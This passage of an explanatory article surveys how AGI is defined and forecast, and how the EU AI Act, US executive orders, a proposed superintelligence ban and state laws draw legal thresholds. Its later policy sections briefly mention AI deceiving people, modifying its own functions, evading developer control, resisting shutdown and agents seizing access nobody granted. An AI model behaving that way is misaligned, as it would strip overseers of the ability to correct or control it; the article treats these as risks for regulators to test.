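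Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and rated them with the rubric, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether others would give the same ratings. Some ratings in the table are debatable, and a sympathetic reader might raise the comment's rating for threshold to partial. Low ratings also don't mean that a claim is false, since a statement like "it's cold outside" can be true without specifying a temperature.

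### Disagreement near a vague destination

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the conflicting verdicts on the same models don't show that AGI is an empty idea, because people disagree more about where a vaguely defined destination is as they approach it. Hikers ten kilometres from a forest all point in the same direction, but at the first scattered trees, some say that they have arrived and others want to walk on until the branches close overhead. Similarly, nobody needed an exact definition to agree that Deep Blue was not an AGI.

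The argument defends the idea of AGI without showing that Astra has reached it. People may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they are looking for different things. Part of the dispute over the 2026 claims is about how much ability is enough, and that part should fade as AI improves. If years of searching found no task that an eight-year-old could do and a model couldn't, Walsh and Chen would have little left to argue about. Maudlin, however, says that no output alone would convince him that a machine was intelligent, so better performance will not bring him closer to agreeing with them.

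## How the definition changes the forecast

Predictions of when AGI will arrive range from next year to the end of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but they are also often predicting different things, which can change the date by decades. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047, but the same chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116.

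### Every task or every occupation

HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents to the question about occupations were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The 69 years between the two forecast dates therefore can't be the time firms would need to buy the machines.

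The forecasts put full automation after HLMI, but it can't logically come later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation could come first, because some tasks are not part of any job. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, expresses disbelief that people would have AI that is better at everything and leave it unused for several generations.

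The same oddity appears in all four rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation 122 years after the first round, held in 2016. An article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results of the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Year of survey | HLMI | All occupations | Gap in years |
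|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The newest figures come from 1,580 researchers and predate GPT-5. Portfolio adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew it.

AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. One likely cause is the order of the questions. Before estimating the date of full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They therefore had in mind a job that is hard to automate, while people who read "every task" may have pictured ordinary tasks and overlooked the hardest ones. The word "task" also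 suggests something short and self-contained, whereas a job includes noticing what needs doing, which Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, did badly.

The earliest dates fit this explanation. In 2023, the researchers gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and full automation a 10 per cent chance by 2037, a gap of only ten years. The dates are much further apart at 50 per cent, as one would expect if many respondents thought a few occupations might take a very long time to automate.

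Late dates also depend more on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers, then combine the curves. Suppose a respondent gives a 30 per cent chance within 50 years and says nothing about later dates. A straight line through that point reaches 50 per cent after 83 years, while a constant chance per year reaches it after 97. This makes a date like 2116 much less reliable than it looks, but the method can't have created the gap between the two questions by itself, because analysts process both the same way.

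Defining the threshold as most tasks rather than all of them can keep one hard-to-automate job from delaying the whole forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a 2019 survey, defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Under that definition, a respondent who thinks surgery won't be automated until 2100 can still give an early date.

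### Two lists of tests

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, avoids words like "every" by listing specific tests. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. In both, a single system has to pass all four tests, so a bundle of programs, each built for one test, would not count.

The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the term AGI for the same target, so forecasts quoted from it at the time as dates for AGI were for what the site now calls weakly general AI. The older version also allowed fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, which would be very hard to check for a model trained on much of the web.

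| Test for "weakly general" AI | Have present systems met it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award | Disputed |
| Score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Very probably |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, from images of the pages | Very probably |
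| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick counted the first three criteria as met in February 2026, crediting GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. However, the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria. A current model could very probably manage the schemas and the maths together, but the Turing test is less certain. GPT-4.5 passed for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, and judges with more time or a better knowledge of chatbots might have identified it as a machine more often.

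The harder question has a different list, which the prediction market Manifold reproduces in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Test for "general" AI | Have present systems met it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
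| Answer questions in many academic fields, with at least 75 per cent right in every field and 90 per cent on average | Probably on average, less certainly in every field |
| Solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt | Plausible |

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and 1,900 the second. The gap of about three years therefore comes mostly from the different lists of criteria, although the two groups of forecasters may not overlap completely.

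Half of the probability for the weakly general system lay between 23 September 2026, which had already passed, and 1 November 2029. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers, but others may expect an existing system to qualify, because the official date will be the day somebody first publicly described the successful system and its abilities.

### Waiting for the last item

A system completes a list of tests only when it has passed every one. If four tests each had a 50 per cent chance of being passed by the end of 2027, and the results were independent, the chance of passing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Each test would need a chance of about 84 per cent to give a 50 per cent chance of passing all four. Real tests are less independent, since a better model tends to improve at several of them, but a single unusual test can still delay completion of the list.

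People disagree about which of the four items is the hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test because it is the only one with an opponent. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* picks *Montezuma's Revenge* and treats the question as settled in spirit since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57 appeared. That was premature, because the question was about one system with both abilities, and GPT-3 wrote text while Agent57 played Atari games.

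The objection has become stronger since then. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games using its maker's harness, which makes it odd to wait for an Atari game from the 1980s. The Atari game is harder in one respect, since its hazards keep moving while the player thinks, whereas the ARC games stay still between moves. Testers could pause the Atari game between moves, but it is unclear from the question whether that would count. There is also little commercial reason to run the test, so the forecast may depend partly on when somebody chooses to do it.

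The movement of the medians suggests that something like this has happened.

| Date | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the date for the easier target moved eight months later, while the date for the harder one moved four months earlier. Forecasters more likely pushed back the easier date because months had gone by without anyone passing the remaining tests than because they had lost confidence in AI progress, which would have moved both dates later. In August 2025, the Metaculus median for the weakly general system had been as early as April 2027. Both dates then moved sharply earlier in the four months that included Astra's launch.

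The rules for settling the harder question leave some room for judgement. Manifold's copy of the question accepts a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. A company could settle the question with a claim about its own product. Brockman's remark in September that "we're there" would not count, because he did not refer to these tests.

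Passing the list might not satisfy many people either. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that settles the harder question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. A specific list makes a forecast easier to score, but the forecast date is for passing the list, not necessarily for reaching AGI.

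### A demanding panel and an automated coder

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much higher standard. Its panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, it asked them about a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

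- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by the standards of 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

A system that did this in every such occupation except accountancy would not meet the definition. A footnote in the same post instead describes the target as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which raises the required level of performance but allows some exceptions.

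The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. News reports can easily omit this condition. Including the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century lowers the probability to 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 50) and 60 per cent by 2065. The median without the condition would then be around 2057, a rough figure because it combines medians from separate answers.

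The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives dates for a much narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system might still be useless at law or medicine. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group reserves "AGI" for AI that equals or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, which it calls "top-expert-dominating AI".

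One of the AI Futures Project's methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the group's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2 and expects an automated coder when it reaches 20. He assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Two other methods, which extrapolate time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. The uplift forecast depends heavily on the starting value. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in one study, moves the date back by about a year, though METR thought its own figures were too low.

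In these forecasts, the group now also assumes that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or anyone else slowing it down. Some of its earlier forecasts left unclear whether they made this assumption.

The table lists the main targets in order of their median dates. Legg's even odds for 2028 refer to another target, a minimal AGI that can do what most people can.

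| Target | What it requires | Date of forecast | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four tests, including an Atari game | October 2026 | None | September 2027 |
| Automated coder | An AI company would give up its engineers before its AI | April 2026 | Fastest feasible progress, stated in August | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| General AI | Four harder tests, including a robot's work | October 2026 | None | November 2030 |
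| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| The panel's AGI | Top-tenth performance in every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | The panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |

The date for HLMI is eight years earlier than the date for the panel's AGI, even though HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's AGI only has to do desk work and may cost five times as much. The panel's system also has to be on sale, and a majority has to recognise it, which could account for some of the difference. The rest must come from differences in who answered, or from respondents who did not take "every task" literally.

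### Definition and pace

Forecasts for the same target vary with the expected pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. At the start of the survey, the best model was this reliable only on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Kokotajlo believes the length of task that models can complete this reliably is doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in about ten months, by early 2027.

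The experts and Kokotajlo are therefore about three years apart on a target that doesn't depend on the meaning of AGI, while their headline dates, 2050 and 2028, are 22 years apart. Differences in definition don't explain all of the other 19 years, because a disagreement about the pace of progress produces a larger gap in dates for more distant targets. But comparing the headline dates makes the disagreement about AI's progress look much larger than it is on tasks they both forecast.

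The experts probably underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed. Some would presumably now predict an earlier date for AGI.

One person's forecast can also change with the definition. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50 per cent chance of it by 2034. The post separately gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will then take less than ten years to actually do half of those jobs. Someone with these views could therefore date AI's takeover of office work to the 2030s or the 2040s, depending on whether "takeover" means being able to do the jobs or actually doing them.

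Kokotajlo's own forecasts show a third way for a date to move. Early in 2026, he moved his forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought it would need an 80 per cent time horizon of one year instead of three. At a steady doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the date about six months earlier. He had changed his mind about which measurement would correspond to the definition of an automated coder, though the definition and the measurements of models had stayed the same.

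Agreeing on a definition would still leave a lot of uncertainty. The panel used a detailed standard, but the middle range of its forecasts still runs from 2039 to 2065. AI Impacts also notes that individual researchers answering the same question disagreed widely. Changes in wording have moved a whole group's median by decades, and two people who accept the same wording can easily differ by as much. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

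The AI Futures Project has since moved towards the fast end. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes its November update, whose title contains the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster, is yet another target, so the title does not give a date for AGI.

### Whether today's methods are enough

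Some surveys cover how AGI might come about rather than when. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Sceptics often cite this figure, but its meaning depends on what the respondents took AGI to be. If they meant Chen and colleagues' standard of sufficient breadth and depth, most of them were denying that bigger models would reach a level that those four academics declared, within a year, had been reached. If they meant a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, they could give the same answer and still expect scaled-up models to do most office work. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Reasoning models were only a few months old,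 and one respondent may have counted their training as a current approach while another counted it as something new.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a more recent poll that supplied a definition. In early October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, but 52.4 per cent said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

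The sample is small, and the question and the people were different, so the difference from the AAAI's 76 per cent is weak evidence that opinion has changed. Some respondents also seem to have used more than one definition of AGI, even though they were given one. Only 20 people (19.4 per cent) said that current methods are sufficient for AGI, while 23 said that AGI is already here. At least three people therefore believed that AGI exists but did not say that current methods are enough to build it.

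## How laws draw the line, and whether they need AGI

Researchers can say in a survey that AGI exists without agreeing on what it is, but legislators need a clearer test, because a company that risks a fine has to know in advance whether a rule covers its software. Most legislators have avoided the term AGI and based their rules on properties that are easier to check, such as how a program produces its output, how much computing went into its training, or whether it can help someone make a weapon.

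### What counts as AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) separates AI from ordinary software, and general models from narrow ones, without using the term AGI. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, text or decisions. The Act's introductory notes exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The definition therefore covers a spam filter that has learned from examples but not a payroll program that multiplies hours by wages.

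"Infers" covers more than statistical inference. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also counts early medical expert systems, which combined rules from doctors to reach a diagnosis. People wrote the rules for both the expert systems and the payroll program. The only difference is that an expert system links its rules into a conclusion that nobody had written down for that patient.

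The same guidelines leave out some methods that do learn from data or solve hard problems:

- software that speeds up or approximates established optimisation methods, with linear and logistic regression as examples
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or drawing charts in a spreadsheet
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves and rates positions with a fixed formula
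- simple predictions, such as forecasting a shop's sales from the average of past sales

The school nurse's line from the first section is a linear regression, so it probably doesn't count as AI under EU law. The European Commission concedes that such methods can infer, but thinks they don't go beyond basic data processing.

Language models differ from logistic regression in complexity rather than in kind. The last step in a language model, which turns internal activity into a probability for each possible next word, is itself a form of logistic regression. The model's power comes from the many layers of learned calculation before that step. Many banks use logistic regression to decide who gets a loan, and the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. If the method alone took a program outside the law, a bank could avoid the rules by choosing an older technique, and a rejected applicant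 would be no better off. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may yet decide otherwise.

### Generality measured by computing power

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This criterion is based on breadth, but like Google DeepMind's "most" cognitive tasks, it includes no list of tasks or required number. The Commission therefore added an indicative test in July 2025. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

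The Act sets a second threshold for what it calls systemic risk. It applies to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets the standard if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Developers can estimate the total with a simple formula:

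Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. Suppose that Clerk, the hypothetical model from the first section, has 200 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its developer would go through these steps:

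1. Clerk infers its outputs from what users type, so a product that contains it is an AI system.
2. Its training took 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and it writes text. Both facts point to a general-purpose model, and its 900 kinds of desk task confirm this.
3. The total is also above 10²⁵, so the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks.
4. The developer may argue that Clerk poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission decides, and it can also designate a model below the threshold.

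Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The developer of a model with systemic risk also has to test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

| Example | Training operations | Likely status in the EU |
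|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk |
| A version of Clerk with 20 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| A model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | AI, but not general-purpose |
| The nurse's line | A few thousand | Probably not AI |

One of the Commission's examples is a transcription model that passes the compute test but doesn't count as general because it does only one thing. The legal definition therefore still depends on the range of tasks a model can do, and compute is a shortcut for applying it.

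### What compute misses

Training compute is a practical measure because a developer knows it before anyone can test the finished model, and can't manipulate it by preparing the model for a particular test. But it doesn't measure what the model can do.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 1.6 × 10²³, barely above the line for a general-purpose model. The Commission can lower the 10²⁵ threshold, but that would also catch weaker models that companies had trained less efficiently.

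A small model can also learn from a large one's answers. The Act counts the computing used to generate such training data, but Clerk could generate a trillion tokens with only about 4 × 10²³ operations, around 2 per cent of the computing used to train it. The small model's total could therefore stay far below 10²⁵ unless regulators also counted the large model's training.

A count of training operations leaves out computing done after training. Using more computing per answer raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, and a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but neither change added to that count.

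The Act partly allows for this. When the Commission designates a model itself, its criteria include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. These are close to the criteria of breadth, transfer and autonomy that recur in definitions of AGI. The Act sets no threshold for any of them and leaves the Commission to judge them.

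### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes.

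According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, the order's stated reason for the new name is that today's frontier systems go well beyond what people imagined when they coined the older term. That reason is about the most advanced models, but the new name applies to everything that federal law already defines as AI, however simple.

Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces that definition. It covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and it lists "model inference" among their methods. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the definition has no exception for basic statistics. It would arguably cover a spreadsheet that fits the nurse's line to new measurements and predicts a child's height. A federal health agency might therefore have to call that spreadsheet Super Intelligence.

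The order has little legal effect for now. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. The firm still advises companies to choose their words carefully when dealing with agencies, because the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Mondaq's alert adds that a government document that doesn't mention artificial intelligence may be using the new name for it.

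The order could matter more through the definition it commissions. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send Trump a draft definition of Super Intelligence for a future law, which Congress would have to pass, and to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), lists the CHIPS and Science Act and the legal basis for federal AI standards among the provisions that such a change could affect. Those laws might no longer cover ordinary software if the new definition required better-than-human performance, but only the name would change if it kept the present wording.

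The 60 days ended on 28 November. The order doesn't specify whether the draft will become public, and reports from that weekend don't mention one. They cover a post in which Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make the new term mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* explains that a Fox News host had annoyed him by saying "artificial". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule for companies would probably need a cost-benefit analysis, and that forcing companies to use a particular word could violate free speech rights.

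### A proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, while Trump was promoting the word "superintelligence". The day before, Trump had told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. The bill would outlaw what researchers usually mean by the word, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as theoretical AI that surpasses even AGI.

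The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until safety rules exist, and create a federal department to write and enforce them. People who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide (*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares this punishment with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

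The sponsors have described the forbidden systems in several ways. A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of fields, or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. An earlier statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

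The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters because a system that matches people across a broad range of domains is an AGI by many definitions, so the summary describes a ban on AGI as well. That ban might even cover existing products, if Chen and colleagues were right in *Nature* that current models have human-level intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, which Brockman said might qualify as AGI.

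Suppose a regulator had to decide whether Clerk is illegal. Clerk matches the median professional at most desk tasks, so it seems to fall under the summary's wording. Under the later wording, it has to exceed human performance, so the answer depends on which humans the regulator compares it with. Clerk beats the best living specialist at only 40 tasks, but it probably beats the average adult at several hundred, because the average adult can't draft a merger contract or interpret a scan. Two honest inspectors with the same test results could therefore disagree about whether the developer had committed a crime.

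American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The recklessness condition would protect a developer who had no reason to suspect a problem, but developers still wouldn't know where the limit is. By comparison, nuclear regulators treat uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, which physicists can measure, but there is no agreed way to measure the share of cognitive domains in which a machine exceeds people.

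The condition about disempowering humanity is closer to what the sponsors fear, but regulators can't test it directly and would have to infer the ability from smaller ones. The bill allows for this by separately banning what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people and modifying one's own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists similar traits, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run despite attempts to shut the system down. The law firm presents these traits as the definition of superintelligence itself, so it may have merged the bill's definition with its list of precursors.

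Some of these traits would make good legal tests. An inspector can give a system a task, try to switch it off partway through and see whether it resists. Other traits are too broad as press reports describe them. Almost any language model can write a false statement that fools someone, and a programming assistant that edits its own settings file has modified its functions in a trivial sense. The new department could specify how much deception or self-modification is too much, and its rules would then largely determine where the line falls.

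The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats have since won majorities in the midterm elections, but Crowell & Moring calls the prospects for AI laws uncertain while Trump is president. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

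### State laws and company thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to broadly trained, adaptable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Every developer of such a model must publish certain facts when releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

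New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same figures after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois also combines compute with revenue. The revenue condition spares small companies the cost of compliance and is easy to check from a company's accounts. It does not measure how dangerous a model is, although few small companies could afford 10²⁶ operations.

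California's law would not cover Clerk, even though its owner makes 20 billion dollars of profit a year, because training it took only 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In the EU, it would count as a systemic risk unless its developer persuaded the Commission otherwise. The two legislatures looked at similar dangers and chose different numbers, and neither can claim that its number marks the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

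California's law describes the dangers much more specifically. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model has to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

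AI companies use similar lists in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For biological weapons, a model crosses one threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Testers can study this by giving the same harmless practice tasks to two groups of novices, only one of which can use the model. If 4 of 50 people succeed without the model and 5 of 50 succeed with it, the model has made little difference, but 25 successes with it would be a serious warning.

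The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This is a narrow form of Nilsson's employment test, covering one job instead of all jobs.

Capability thresholds measure dangerous abilities more directly than compute thresholds do, but the test results depend on how hard the testers try. A poor test harness can make a dangerous model look safe. The companies also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and can change both. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on the day of Trump's order, would add outside auditors. Despite its name, the accord deals with specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It is voluntary, though the firm thinks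 regulators could act against a company that signed it and then ignored it.

| Rule | Trigger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Ignores efficiency and later computing, unless the Commission steps in |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above 500 million dollars for the main duties | Revenue doesn't measure danger |
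| Sanders and Casar's bill | Exceeding people in most domains, or being able to disempower humanity | No agreed test |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill of June 2026 | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, for emergency orders | Depends on one official's judgement |
| Company policies | Specific dangerous abilities | The companies set their own limits |

None of these triggers uses the term AGI. Congress used it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which directed the Defense Department to set up a steering committee to plan for future AI, including technologies that could lead to AGI. No company's duties under the act depend on whether a system counts as AGI, so the term's exact meaning has little legal weight there. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier models" instead, and according to the Congressional Research Service it expands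 voluntary oversight without requiring a licence.

### Whether policy needs AGI as a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think legislators are right to leave AGI out of their laws. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was an unmistakable event with immediate military consequences. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, they argue, the announcement would not help firms plan or governments choose safeguards. It might change who gets paid under a contract, as it once would have between OpenAI and Microsoft, but it would not by itself change the economy, because firms would still need years or decades to reorganise their work around the new systems.

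This is convincing for employment policy, because a ministry can watch adoption as it happens. It is less convincing for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption, such as a single group using a model to design a pathogen.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system capable of running a power station can do so only if someone gives it access, and governments can regulate that decision. The distinction is useful and matches Google DeepMind's separate scale for autonomy, but it assumes that people control access. Crowell & Moring refers to recent cyber breaches that AI agents made possible, and an agent that can break into a system can acquire power that nobody gave it.

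A second group of critics objects to AGI as a research goal. In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, since people who use it want different things. They also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when researchers promise a system that will do everything and put off deciding what it is for, whom it should serve and how to test it. They recommend specific goals, more variety among them and a larger say for people outside the field. A regulator who waited for AGI before acting would similarly put off deciding which harms to prevent.

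The best reply is that some dangers come from a combination of properties. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of Metaculus, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest risk comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. He would hold their developers to much stricter liability than the developers of systems with only one or two of these properties. A powerful system without autonomy still needs a person to direct it, and a narrow one can't easily find another way to reach its goal when the first is blocked.

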